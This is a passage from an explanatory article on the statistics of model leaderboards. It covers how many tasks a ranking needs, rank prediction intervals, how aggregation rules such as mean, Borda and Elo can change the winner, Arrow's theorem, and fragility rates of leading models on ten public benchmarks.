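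HARENA is good evidence that CNN-HAR is among the best eight models, but weak evidence that it is the best. Fourteen of the datasets do not appear in any model's original publication, so the designers are less likely to have tuned a model to them, though they could have used them without reporting it. The eight leading models overall also took the first eight places on those 14 datasets.

Comparing two halves also exaggerates how unreliable one ranking is, because both halves contain errors. *STRABLE* ranked combinations of text-processing and prediction methods on separate halves of 54 tables each, and found a τ of 0.86, with 7% of pairs in the opposite order. To correct for the exaggeration, it extrapolated to the full 108 tables and estimated that their ranking would agree with the ranking over the whole population of such tables with a τ of about 0.93, with 3.5% of pairs in the wrong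 order. Two samples disagree with each other about twice as much as either disagrees with the population when the benchmark is very large, and about 1.4 times as much at realistic sizes.

If the same factor applies to HARENA, a ranking based on 14 of its datasets would have about 11% of pairs in the wrong order, not 16%.

The estimate of 0.93 is for a population with the same mix of tables as the benchmark. *STRABLE* also compared the ranking on the third of its tables with the most words per cell with the ranking on the third with the fewest. τ was only 0.09, so the two rankings were almost unrelated. Free text was the leading type of text in five of the 108 tables. For someone whose own tables are full of product reviews, a ranking from similar tables is a better guide, even if it comes from far fewer of them. Results also differ by type of dataset in HARENA, where Random Forest, an older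 method, has an average rank of 13.1 on datasets with fewer than nine sensor channels and 6.1 on the rest.

The number of tasks needed also depends on how close the models are in performance. Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think*, tested seven algorithms that look for unusual cases, such as fraudulent payments. They had 690 datasets and usually drew 100 at random for each trial benchmark. Across 1,016 settings, five algorithms each came first more than 10% of the time, one came first once, and one never did. The choice of datasets is only part of the explanation, because the settings also varied the algorithms' adjustable parameters, the scoring metric and the random starting values. The parameters mattered about as much as the datasets, while the metric and the starting values mattered less.

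Klüttermann and colleagues recommend at least 200 datasets. With that many, an algorithm's rank varies by about 0.2 places from one setting to another, and adding more datasets helps less and less because the other sources of variation remain. But the average ranks of all seven algorithms lie within 1.51 places, so neighbours are only 0.25 places apart on average, and some would still often change places. 200 datasets is a reasonable guide for these seven algorithms, but there is no reason to expect the same number elsewhere.

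### Tasks that arrive after the models

Even a large random sample of past tasks may be a poor guide to future ones. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasting models on public data such as river flow, air quality and market prices. Each model had to submit its forecast before the real values existed. The main results cover ten datasets in June 2026.

Three older benchmarks with fixed historical data ranked the models in almost the same order, with Chronos-2 first, followed by TiRex and TimesFM-2.5. On the live data, Moirai-2.0 and Toto-1.0 ranked highest, and Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 ranked lowest. All these rankings use the same measure, which scores a forecast by the probabilities it gives to possible outcomes. Benchmarks built in similar ways can share the same bias, so the agreement between the three older ones was weaker evidence that Chronos-2 would also lead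 on new data than it might have seemed.

Wen and colleagues explain the reversal mainly by drift, meaning that the data change over time and some models handle this better, but other explanations are possible. TimesFM-2.5 had the best average rank of all 12 models for its single best guesses, but did only about as well as a simple moving average on probabilities. Its probabilities may be poor, as Wen and colleagues conclude, but a fault in how the benchmark converts the models' output could produce the same pattern.

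The leader also changed from week to week, with Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS each ranking first in one of four weekly snapshots. Moirai-2.0, which had led in June, led none of them. With so few datasets and so little time, chance could explain much of this movement. Either way, one week's leader was a poor predictor of the next week's.

### Predicting a model's rank on a new task

A person with one new task may care less about the best average than about where a model is likely to rank on that task. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, calculate a rank prediction interval for this purpose. With rank 1 as the best, the method works as follows:

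1. On each task, compare every pair of models with a paired test and correct for the number of comparisons.
2. Find each model's best plausible rank on that task, which is one plus the number of models that are significantly better. Its worst plausible rank is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse.
3. For each model, sort its best plausible ranks over all the tasks, and do the same with its worst plausible ranks.
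4. Ignore a chosen share of extreme results at each end. The interval runs from the lowest remaining best rank to the highest remaining worst rank.

Neuhof and Benjamini tried this on MMLU with 15 models. They set aside ten subjects at random and calculated the intervals from the other 47, taking the 12th value from each end. If a new subject comes from the same population, a model's best plausible rank on it is equally likely to fall into any of 48 positions among the 47 sorted ones, so the chance that it falls beyond the 12th value is at most 12/48, or 25%. The other end adds up to another 25%, and error within a task adds 5%. The interval therefore contains the model's true rank on a new subject at least 45% of the time.

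The intervals met this target on the ten held-out subjects for every model. The target is easy to meet, because an interval that missed half the time would also have met it. The held-out subjects were also chosen at random from the same 57, which guarantees the key assumption, so the test gives no evidence about tasks outside MMLU.

A stronger guarantee requires more tasks. With eight tasks, even an interval from a model's best observed rank to its worst can guarantee at most 7/9 (78%) coverage, before allowing for error within tasks. To guarantee more with eight tasks, every model's interval would have to run from first place to last.

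The method also gave useful results on TabArena, a leaderboard of 44 models that make predictions from data tables, tested on 51 datasets. TabArena ranks models by Elo score, a rating based on wins and losses. One version of KNN, a simple method that predicts from similar past cases, had a higher Elo score than five other models, but its prediction interval was at the bottom, along with those of the other KNN versions.

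Two of the best models, CatBoost and RealMLP, had identical rank intervals, although CatBoost's rank was uncertain on most datasets and RealMLP's was clear on some and uncertain on others. RealMLP's rank was more certain on regression datasets, where the model predicts a number, and Neuhof and Benjamini conclude that it would probably beat CatBoost on a new regression dataset. The narrower intervals alone don't establish this, because they show only that RealMLP's rank is more certain, not that it is better.

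A prediction interval estimates the range of future results, while a confidence interval around an average estimates the range of the true average. The table gives both for A's lead over B, in points instead of ranks. The calculations assume that the per-task differences follow a bell curve, which is only roughly true because of task 1, and that their mean and spread would be the same in a longer suite.

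| 95% interval | From 10 tasks | From 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A's average lead over B | −2.6 to +4.6 | +0.7 to +1.3 |
| A's advantage over B on one new task | −11.0 to +13.0 | −8.9 to +10.9 |

With a thousand tasks, we could be sure that A has the higher average, but we would know little more about which model will do better on the next task, because measuring the spread between tasks more precisely doesn't reduce it. Neuhof and Benjamini found the same in simulations with ten models. In one set of conditions, increasing the number of tasks from 20 to 60 only reduced the average width of the prediction intervals from 32% to 31% of the full range of ranks.

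### Whether more tasks help

Two published results seem to disagree about whether adding tasks helps. Roque and colleagues report that using six datasets instead of three cuts the risk of picking the wrong method as best by about 40%. Oh ran the three tests of effect size, win rate and breakdown point on randomly chosen MMLU subjects. About 30% of model pairs failed at least one test with 7 subjects, and 39% did with all 57. Oh describes the failure rates as stable and concludes that adding tasks doesn't solve the problem.

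The two results measure different things. The 40% appears to be the fall in the number of methods that could come first if someone chose the datasets to favour them. With three datasets, that number was seven out of 13, so a 40% fall would leave about four. The number has to fall as the selection grows, because only one method can come first when the selection includes every dataset. The result is good evidence that larger selections leave less room for cherry-picking, but it isn't an estimate of how often a random choice of datasets gives the wrong winner.

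A formula in *STRABLE* gives that probability more directly. Let ρ be the effect size over the whole population of tasks instead of one suite. If *k* tasks are a random sample, the chance that the truly better model has the higher mean score is approximately

$$P=\Phi\left(\rho\sqrt{k}\right)$$

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The table gives this chance for suites of different sizes.

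| Tasks (*k*) | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 61% | 71% | 92% |
| 29 | 70% | 86% | 99.6% |
| 57 | 77% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 200 | 92% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

More tasks help to identify the model with the better average. With a true effect size of 0.2, the chance of identifying it correctly rises from 71% with eight tasks to 93% with 57. But if the per-task differences follow a bell curve, the better model still wins only 58% of the tasks, however many there are. Effect size, win rate and breakdown point all describe how an advantage is spread over tasks. A larger suite measures that spread more accurately but doesn't change it.

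Small suites can make a lead look more solid than it is. If two models are equally good on average, chance often produces a large difference between them on only seven tasks, so the apparent leader fails Oh's test of effect size only about 38% of the time. With 57 tasks, it fails about 86% of the time. The failure rate can therefore rise just because more tasks make negligible leads easier to detect.

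The breakdown test also depends on the number of tasks, because tasks can only be removed whole. With seven subjects, removing one takes away 14% of the suite and removing two takes away 29%, so a lead fails at the threshold of 0.2 only if removing a single subject ends it. With 57 subjects, a lead fails if removing 11 or fewer (up to 19% of the suite) ends it. With four tasks or fewer, no lead can fail, because removing even one task takes away at least a quarter of the suite. The win-rate test, by contrast, is stricter in a small suite, because the leader has to win five subjects out of seven (71%) but only 35 out of 57 (61%).

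Oh attributes the failures to "structural heterogeneity rather than an insufficient sample size", meaning real differences between the subjects. That is plausible, but a failure rate of 30% with seven subjects and 39% with 57 isn't enough to show it. The coarse steps and chance variation in small samples could hide an improvement or create an apparent decline. Separating these effects would require checking how often the leader on seven subjects also leads on the other 50.

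The number of tasks needed also depends on which rival the leader is compared with. Suppose a leader beats one rival by one point on average, with a standard deviation of two points across tasks, and another by four points, with a standard deviation of ten. The effect sizes are 0.5 and 0.4. In a new suite of eight tasks, the first rival would overtake the leader about 8% of the time and the second about 13%, even though the second is further behind on average. *STRABLE* makes this point with a similar example. A model that is excellent on some kinds of task and poor on others can take first place in a small suite more easily than a consistent runner-up.

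The variety of the tasks can matter as much as their number. In *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, Gusev and Zaytsev (2026) looked for small selections of datasets that would rank models nearly the same way as a full suite. One of their methods starts with an unusual dataset and repeatedly adds the one that differs most from those already chosen. It compares datasets only by their properties, such as size, and doesn't use the models' results. On 112 time-series datasets, the best of their methods needed five datasets to produce a ranking with a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with the full suite's ranking. Several methods also did better than random selection on 57 language tasks, but they were hardly better than random on 30 datasets for recommender systems (programs that suggest products or films).

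Two rankings with a correlation of 0.95 can still have different winners. The correlation here is also with the ranking on the full suite, so it doesn't show how models would rank on tasks outside it. Expanding MMLU from 57 subjects to 500, all still multiple-choice, would make the ranking on multiple-choice questions more certain, but a few writing or programming tasks would be better evidence of whether the leader is good at anything else.

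## Whether another way of averaging would change the winner

Combining the same task scores in a different way can also change which model wins. The table shows the results of nine aggregation rules for two invented models, A and B, first on their own and then with a third model, C. C scores lower than A on every task and never comes first.

| Rule | A and B alone | With C added |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | A, 70 to 69 | A, 70 to 69 |
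| Geometric mean | A, 69.7 to 68.7 | A, 69.7 to 68.7 |
| Interquartile mean | A, 69.8 to 68.7 | A, 69.8 to 68.7 |
| Median | tie at 69.5 | tie at 69.5 |
| Mean after min-max normalization | B, 0.60 to 0.40 | A, 0.67 to 0.63 |
| Average rank (lower is better) | B, 1.4 to 1.6 | A, 1.6 to 1.7 |
| Average win rate | B, 0.60 to 0.40 | A, 0.70 to 0.65 |
| Elo rating | B, by 70 points | A, by 28 points |
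| Tasks won against the other | B, 6 to 4 | B, 6 to 4 |

By average rank, B loses first place to A when C joins the comparison, although A's and B's scores stay the same. C scores between A and B on tasks 1, 3 and 4, so B drops from second to third on those tasks. B's average rank worsens from 1.4 to 1.7, while A's stays at 1.6 because A beats C on every task.

### Rules that use the size of the scores

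Taking the mean treats a point as worth the same on every task. *What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) shows how misleading this can be when tasks use different scales. In its invented example, three systems (here called X, Y and Z) do six tasks, and lower scores are better.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Sum of scores | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
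| X | 0.3 | 5 | 10 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 16.72 | 13 |
| Y | 0.1 | 4 | 13 | 0.01 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 19.61 | 12 |
| Z | 0.0 | 3 | 15 | 0.03 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 20.23 | 11 |

X has the best total because of task 3. Without that task, the totals for X, Y and Z are 6.72, 6.61 and 5.23, and the order reverses because lower totals are better. Recording task 3 in units ten times as large, such as centimetres instead of millimetres, would also put Z first. The task 3 scores would become 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5, and Z would have the lowest total, although the models' ranks on task 3 would stay the same.

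Real benchmarks have the same problem. *TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) tested ten language models on four data science competitions. The best prediction error was about 8.7 in one competition and about 0.056 in another. A 1% improvement in the first is larger than the whole error in the second, so the second would barely affect a raw average. A third competition used a measure where higher is better.

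Pinchuk therefore used min-max normalization, which reverses the sign of errors and then rescales each task so that the best model gets 1 and the worst gets 0:

$$\text{normalized score}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{worst}}{\text{best}-\text{worst}}$$

This keeps the relative size of the gaps within a task, but the scale depends on which models are included. One very poor model pushes the others close to 1. If the models are nearly tied, the formula spreads their tiny differences over the whole range from 0 to 1. With only two models, the winner of a task gets 1 and the loser gets 0 however close they were, so the normalized mean is the win rate, which is why B beats A by this rule until C joins.

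The geometric mean multiplies *k* scores and takes the *k*th root, so it compares models by the ratios of their scores rather than the differences. It is useful for comparing a model's errors with those of a fixed baseline. Suppose a model's error is half the baseline's on one task and twice the baseline's on another. The ordinary mean of these ratios is 1.25, so the model looks 25% worse. Dividing the baseline's errors by the model's gives 2 and 0.5, which also average 1.25, so the baseline looks 25% worse. The geometric mean is 1 whichever way the ratios are taken.

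Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, use this rule for a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks. Their skill score for a model with error *E* on each task is

$$S=1-\left(\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{E_i}{E_{\text{baseline},i}}\right)^{1/k}$$

A skill score of 0.47 means that the model's errors are 47% lower than the baseline's, in this averaged sense. The choice of baseline doesn't affect the ranking, because it cancels out when we compare two models. But a single ratio close to zero can outweigh many ordinary ones, so Shchur and colleagues limit each ratio to between 0.01 and 100. (The choice of baseline can affect the ranking if any ratio reaches those limits.)

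Relative measures can also exaggerate differences between nearly perfect scores. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) introduces a family of models for data tables and reports their results on the TabArena leaderboard. One of its measures, improvability, is how far a model falls short of the top result on each dataset. The standard version of TabPFN-3.5 beats a rival, TabFM+, on Elo rating but trails it on improvability (7.0% against 5.8%, where lower is better). Prior Labs traces most of this gap to two datasets where the models are almost perfect, so a tiny absolute difference is a large share of the remaining error.

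The median uses only the middle of the ranked scores, so A could score 100 on task 4 instead of 81 and its median would still be 69.5. The interquartile mean, which Agarwal and colleagues recommend for reinforcement learning, averages the middle half of the scores. With ten tasks, it usually leaves out the two highest and the two lowest. A still leads B by this rule because A's 75 on task 1 stays in. The difference between the models on that task is unusual, but the rule removes only unusual scores, and 75 is an ordinary score for A.

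### Why average rank, win rate and Elo agree

A model's average win rate is the chance that it beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task. Shchur and colleagues give a short proof that it always ranks models in the same order as their average rank. Suppose *M* models do a task and there are no ties. The model with rank *r* beats *M* − *r* of its *M* − 1 rivals, so its win rate on that task is

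$$\frac{M-r}{M-1}=1-\frac{r-1}{M-1}$$

Averaging over the tasks gives

$$W=1-\frac{\bar r-1}{M-1}$$

where *r̄* is the average rank. A better average rank therefore always means a higher average win rate. With C included, A's average rank of 1.6 gives 1 − 0.6/2 = 0.70, and B's 1.7 gives 0.65. Ties don't change the result if tied models share the average of their ranks and each tie counts as half a win. The Borda count, a voting rule that gives *M* − *r* points for rank *r*, also produces the same order.

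Elo ratings from the Bradley–Terry model rank models in the same order as their total wins, provided that every model has done every task. Fitting sets the ratings so that each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number. If A is rated above B, the formula gives A a better chance than B against every other model, and a better than even chance against B. A's expected total is therefore higher than B's, and so is its actual total.

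The ratings can be misleading about a single pair. With C included, A's rating is 28 points above B's, which implies that A beats B on 54% of tasks, but A beats B on 40%. A's high rating comes from its ten wins over C.

This equivalence can fail when models have been tested on different tasks. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, used Elo to combine public results for 288 models on 452 benchmarks, because a weighted average of the scores "would mix benchmark difficulty, scale, and spread". A benchmark affects only the models with a published score on it. Companies often choose which results to publish, so a company could raise its model's rating by leaving out benchmarks where the model does badly. Hudson also warns that ratings may shift as new models and benchmarks are added.

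On fev-bench, Chronos-2 came first by both average win rate and skill score, but the two measures ranked some lower models differently. FlowState was fourth by win rate and sixth by skill score, and TabPFN-TS was the reverse. The difference was more extreme for AutoETS, an automatic statistical method. Its average win rate was 33%, above the baseline's 20%, but its averaged errors were 27% higher than the baseline's. Very large errors on a few tasks would explain this, because a win rate doesn't measure the size of errors.

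On part of TabArena, first place also depends on the measure used. Prior Labs calls its models a new state of the art, and the strongest version, TabPFN-3.5-Thinking, leads across all 51 datasets by Elo, number of wins and improvability. On the 36 smallest datasets, it still leads TabFM+ by Elo (1824 to 1806), but TabFM+ has more wins (7.5 to 5.3) and lower (better) improvability (6.0% to 6.4%). The confidence intervals for the two Elo ratings overlap almost completely, so the order by Elo could easily be due to chance.

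### Elections with tasks as voters

Voting theory studies how to combine many rankings into one. If each task is treated as a voter that ranks the models, any voting rule can produce a leaderboard. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) proposes eight rules. On the invented table with all three models, B wins under six of them and A wins under the other two.

| Rule | Which model wins | Winner |
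|---|---|---|
| Plurality | the one with the most first places | B, 6 to 4 |
| Borda | the one with the most points (2 for first place, 1 for second, 0 for third) | A, 14 to 13 |
| Dowdall | the one with the most points (1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third) | B, 7.5 to 7 |
| Threshold | the one with the fewest last places | A, 0 to 3 |
| Baldwin | the last one left after repeatedly removing the lowest Borda score | B |
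| Condorcet | the one that beats every other model on more tasks than it loses | B |
| Copeland | the one with the most rivals beaten, minus rivals it loses to | B |
| Minimax | the one whose worst defeat is smallest | B |

Someone who wants to avoid bad results has a reason to prefer the threshold rule, and one who wants the best model on as many tasks as possible has a reason to prefer plurality. The mean doesn't exactly match either aim.

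Rofin and colleagues applied the rules to two older language suites, GLUE and SuperGLUE, whose leaderboards include a human baseline. Most of the rules kept the same winner on GLUE. But the human baseline rose from 15th place by mean score to second by plurality and Dowdall, because people had the best score on several tasks. On SuperGLUE, a model had the highest mean score, but humans came first by plurality, Dowdall and Copeland. Whether AI had overtaken people on SuperGLUE therefore depended partly on the aggregation rule.

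Choosing the task weights gives even more freedom to change the winner. On SuperGLUE, 10 of 22 systems could each at least match every rival in a weighted majority of tasks if someone chose the weights to suit that system. For Google's T5 model, this could mean giving all the weight to two scores, so the result would be weak evidence of T5's general ability.

Colombo and colleagues prefer the Kemeny consensus, the ranking that has the fewest disagreements with the tasks over how to order each pair of models. In the invented table, the order B, A, C has seven disagreements, because four tasks put A above B and three put C above B. The order A, B, C has nine, so the Kemeny consensus puts B first.

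Finding this ranking can take too long with many models, so Colombo and colleagues use the Borda count as an approximation. The Borda ranking has at most five times as many disagreements as the best ranking, but it can have a different winner, as it does here.

In a simulation with 20 systems and 20 tasks, Colombo and colleagues replaced some tasks' scores with scores that ranked the systems in reverse order. Replacing between two and five tasks, depending on the setting, was enough to ruin the ranking by mean, while a two-stage Borda count withstood about ten replacements. The replacement scores were generally further apart than the true ones, which particularly disadvantages the mean. The simulation is therefore good evidence that rank methods limit the damage from tasks with unusually wide gaps between scores, but weaker evidence that they are better when all tasks have similar scales.

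### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

There may be no model that wins the most head-to-head comparisons, although choosing a winner this way seems fair. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this from HELM, a framework that tests language models on several measures at once. The paper compares three models on the formal logic subject of MMLU by accuracy, response time and length of output, where shorter is better.

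| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model therefore loses to another on two of the three measures, a pattern called a Condorcet cycle.

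The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result in 1950. With at least two voters and three candidates, no rule that uses only the voters' rankings can meet all five of these conditions:

1. It works for every possible combination of rankings.
2. It always gives a complete ranking without cycles.
3. If every voter puts one candidate above another, so does the final ranking.
4. No single voter decides every comparison.
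5. The order of two candidates depends only on how the voters order those two. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Counting head-to-head majorities fails the second condition because it can produce cycles. The Borda count and average win rate fail the fifth, as the example of adding C to A and B shows. The theorem doesn't cover the mean, which uses the size of the scores, and adding another model can't change the order of two means. Rofin and colleagues confirmed this on GLUE by starting with two random systems and adding the rest one at a time. The additions changed the order about eight times on average under the Borda count, and never under the mean. But using the mean requires assuming that points on different tasks are comparable.

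In HELM's version of MMLU, Gordienko and colleagues found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects when they combined accuracy with speed or output length. When they ordered models by average rank instead, adding one model reversed the order of two others in 44 subjects. On high school world history, for example, Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15 models already in the comparison. It was also faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude's speed rank by one place and left GPT-3.5's unchanged. Claude fell from third to fifth overall, behind GPT-3.5.

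These figures show how easily someone looking for a problem can find one, not how often a typical comparison goes wrong. Gordienko and colleagues also checked 198,702 combinations of subject, models and measures, most with three to five models. Ranking the models by a majority of the measures produced no cycles in 94% of the combinations, compared with 67% for random rankings. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, the share without cycles was 81%.

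*Beyond Arrow* also credits Zhang and Hardt with using Arrow's theorem in 2024 to describe a trade-off between diversity and stability in benchmark suites. The invented table shows how this trade-off can arise. Adding C reverses the order of A and B because C comes between them on some tasks and below both on others, which couldn't happen if every task ranked the models in the same order. More varied tasks give more information about the models, but they also make it easier for a third model to change how two others compare.

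### When the impossibility disappears

Arrow's first condition requires a rule to handle every possible combination of rankings, but real benchmarks may never produce the combinations that lead to cycles. Gordienko and colleagues describe three patterns that prevent cycles, though the first two require an odd number of voters.

Rankings are *single-peaked* if we can line up the models so that each ranking has one top model and places the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. On MMLU's human aging subject, one version of GPT-4 ranks first on accuracy, GPT-3.5 on speed, and an older version of GPT-4 on output length. All three rankings are single-peaked when the older GPT-4 is in the middle of the line. It ranks above each of the other two models on two of the three measures, so it is the clear winner even though each measure puts a different model first.

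Rankings are *group-separable* if every set of three or more models can be split into two groups so that each voter ranks all of one group above all of the other. Voters may disagree about which group is better. Rankings are *distance-restricted* if any two voters disagree about at most one pair of models. When any of these patterns holds, head-to-head majorities meet all of Arrow's conditions except the first.

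At least one pattern held on all 57 MMLU subjects in 47% of the combinations of models and measures. The patterns held most often when the measures were nearly the same. Single-peakedness held on all subjects in 99% of the combinations that used only accuracy, but those measures were four slightly different ways of checking the same answers, so they disagreed little. It held on all subjects in 33% of the combinations that included speed or length. All three patterns also became less common as the number of models grew, so these results are less reassuring for a leaderboard with dozens of entries.

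Any one of these patterns guarantees a ranking without cycles, but such a ranking can also occur without them. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine learning data, only four had one of the patterns, yet 40 gave a ranking without cycles. On another 21, one model beat all the others, though some of the models below it formed a cycle.

In the HELM results, the voters are different measures of performance on one subject. In most state-of-the-art claims, the voters are the tasks, and a single measure such as accuracy is used for all of them. The cycles in 51 subjects therefore don't show that majority voting across subjects would produce cycles when models are ranked by accuracy alone.

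### How many tasks a developer would have to train on

In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) treated tasks as voters in an election between models. They used the accuracy of 22 models on MMLU and of 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a suite of 24 reasoning tasks. In each suite, one model won more tasks than it lost against every other model, so there was no cycle at the top.

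They mainly asked how easily a developer could reach first place by training a model on the test questions. They assumed that this would give the model a perfect score on the chosen tasks and leave its other scores unchanged. Under the mean, the developer can train on the fewest tasks by starting with those where the model has the most room to improve and stopping once the gains cover its deficit. In the invented suite, C is 10 points behind A in total. Raising C's score on task 5 from 58 to 100 would gain 42 points, so one task is enough under the mean, while C would need four under average rank.

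The table gives the number of tasks that the median model would need under each rule.

| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Head-to-head majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Average win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Under the majority rule, a model never needs top scores on more than half the tasks, because half is enough to at least tie with every rival. The typical model needed exactly half. Average win rate is harder to manipulate because losses on the remaining tasks still lower the model's average. If the leader wins 96% of its comparisons and a typical model wins 50%, the typical model would need first place on about 92% of the tasks to catch up.

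But the typical model is far from first place, and the developers with the most to gain are those already near the top. On BIG-Bench Hard, the share of models that could reach first place by training on five tasks or fewer was about 1% under the mean, 0.5% under average win rate, and 0.3% under the majority rule. On MMLU, three of 22 models could do so under the mean and only one under average win rate, which must be the existing leader because it needs no training.

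The assumptions favour the developer, since training on leaked questions may raise scores only partly and can make a model worse at other tasks. The study also leaves out manipulation through extra entries. Average win rate depends on which models are included, so the maker of A could move it ahead of B into first place by entering C, a slightly weaker model with strengths similar to A's. This wouldn't work under the mean. Switching from the mean to average win rate may therefore make a leaderboard harder to manipulate through training but easier to manipulate through extra entries.

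### The case for the mean

According to Gordienko and colleagues, HELM's maintainers first chose average win rate because HELM's tests used different measures. In 2025 the maintainers used the mean score for a newer suite, HELM Capabilities, because a model's average win rate depended on the other models in the comparison and could change a lot after small changes in the scores.

Small changes in score can greatly change the number of tasks a model wins. If the invented model A scored 1.1 points more on each of tasks 5, 6, 7 and 9, its mean would rise by only 0.44 points, but it would beat B on eight tasks instead of four. If each task has about a hundred questions, 1.1 points is roughly one more correct answer per task.

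Rank methods are sensitive to such small differences because they ignore the size of each win, as does the win rate between two models. The mean takes the size of every difference into account, and when the tasks are equally likely to come up, it is also the score a user can expect on average.

Whether this is an advantage depends on what a point represents on each task. If one task is scored in seconds and another in millions of dollars of error, a raw mean is nearly meaningless, and ranks or ratios are safer. If every score is a percentage of correct answers, the problem of scale is much smaller, although five points may still be harder to gain on one task than on another. Switching to ranks would then discard information about how much better A is at task 1 to fix a problem that is already small.

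## How often leading models pass the tests on ten leaderboards

In a position paper at ICML 2026, Oh tested how often real leading models fail the way the invented model A does against B. Oh found that the leader fails at least one of the tests of effect size, win rate and breakdown point in more than half of comparisons between top models.

### The ten tables

Oh took ten tables of scores from public leaderboards at various dates in 2025, so they don't include today's leading language models. In each table, Oh ranked the models by mean score, kept the top 20, and compared every pair. The forecasting benchmark had only 17 models, and Oh used 14. This gave 190 pairs for each set of 20 models and 91 for each set of 14, or 1,702 in total. The model with the higher mean was the pair's leader. To pass, a leader needed an effect size above 0.2, a win rate above 0.6 and a breakdown point above 0.2.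 The fragility rate is the share of pairs in which the leader missed at least one of these thresholds.

The MMLU scores come from HELM. LiveBench tests language models on questions drawn from recent competitions, papers and news, and replaces about a sixth of them each month. Open ASR compares speech recognition systems by how many words they get wrong. Open VLM tests models on questions about images, and VBench rates AI-generated video. Oh split TabArena's 51 datasets into binary classification (two possible answers), multiclass classification (more than two) and regression. TSFM-Bench, the forecasting benchmark, appears twice, once with absolute errors and once with squared errors.

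| Table | Tasks | Lead of first over second | Fail effect size | Fail win rate | Fail breakdown point | Fragility rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | 57 | 0.08% | 23.2% | 33.7% | 35.3% | 39.5% |
| Open VLM | 29 | 1.05% | 25.8% | 20.5% | 40.5% | 42.1% |
| LiveBench | 21 | 1.41% | 21.6% | 39.5% | 35.8% | 44.2% |
| Open ASR | 8 | 1.87% | 30.0% | 34.7% | 32.1% | 45.8% |
| VBench | 16 | 1.45% | 21.6% | 34.2% | 47.4% | 53.7% |
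| TabArena regression | 13 | 1.41% | 3.2% | 46.8% | 54.7% | 58.4% |
| TabArena multiclass | 8 | 0.46% | 43.7% | 41.6% | 51.6% | 58.9% |
| TabArena binary | 30 | 0.09% | 27.9% | 37.9% | 58.9% | 61.1% |
| TSFM-Bench, absolute error | 72 | 0.74% | 28.6% | 46.2% | 57.1% | 61.5% |
| TSFM-Bench, squared error | 72 | 1.32% | 54.9% | 60.4% | 74.7% | 74.7% |

When these percentages are converted back into pairs, 26% of the 1,702 leaders fail on effect size, 38% on win rate and 47% on breakdown point, while 52% fail at least one test. Of the 891 fragile pairs, 797 (89%) fail the breakdown test, including every fragile pair in forecasting by squared error.

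The two forecasting tables cover the same models and datasets, but squaring the errors raises the fragility rate from 61.5% to 74.7%. Oh explains that squaring amplifies outliers. An error ten times as large counts a hundred times as much, so one unusual dataset can decide the ranking.

A statistically significant difference can still be fragile. In the squared-error table, 59 of the 91 differences were significant under Wilcoxon's test and 68 pairs were fragile, so at least 36 pairs were both. Some of the significant results may favour the model with the lower mean. In 45% of these pairs, the leader didn't win a majority of the tasks.

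Oh suggests that language models have lower rates because the top ones have similar architectures. For tabular data, Oh suggests that boosted decision trees and neural networks each do best on different kinds of dataset. Both explanations are plausible, but Oh didn't test them. The tables also aren't quite comparable, because the top 20 on Open VLM are the best 7% of 284 models, whereas the 14 forecasting models are most of their leaderboard.

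### How much the rate depends on the cut-offs

On MMLU, Oh repeated the analysis with shorter and longer lists of models:

| Top models included | Fail effect size | Fail win rate | Fail breakdown point | Fragility rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35.6% | 40.0% | 48.9% | 53.3% |
| 20 | 23.2% | 33.7% | 35.3% | 39.5% |
| 30 | 23.0% | 28.3% | 35.9% | 38.9% |
| 40 | 19.1% | 24.6% | 30.1% | 32.6% |
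| 50 | 14.6% | 19.1% | 23.4% | 25.2% |
| 60 | 12.0% | 15.7% | 18.9% | 20.5% |

The rate falls because a longer list has more pairs of models that are far apart. MMLU's fragility rate therefore depends on how many models the list includes. Shorter lists are more relevant to state-of-the-art claims, which are about the top of the ranking.

Even in the shorter lists, most pairs don't include the first-place model. With 20 models, it is in 19 of the 190 pairs, and across all ten tables the first-place models are in about 10% of the pairs. The published rates don't separate these pairs from the rest, so a rate of 50% could arise whether the first-place model passes against every rival or fails against all of them.

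The best model on MMLU led the second by 0.07 percentage points, and it almost certainly failed the test of effect size. For it to pass, the differences between the two models' scores on the 57 subjects would need a standard deviation below 0.35 points. That is hardly possible, because one answer is worth a whole point in a subject with 100 questions. The lead is also only about a quarter of the standard error of one model's score on a test of this length, so chance could easily explain it.

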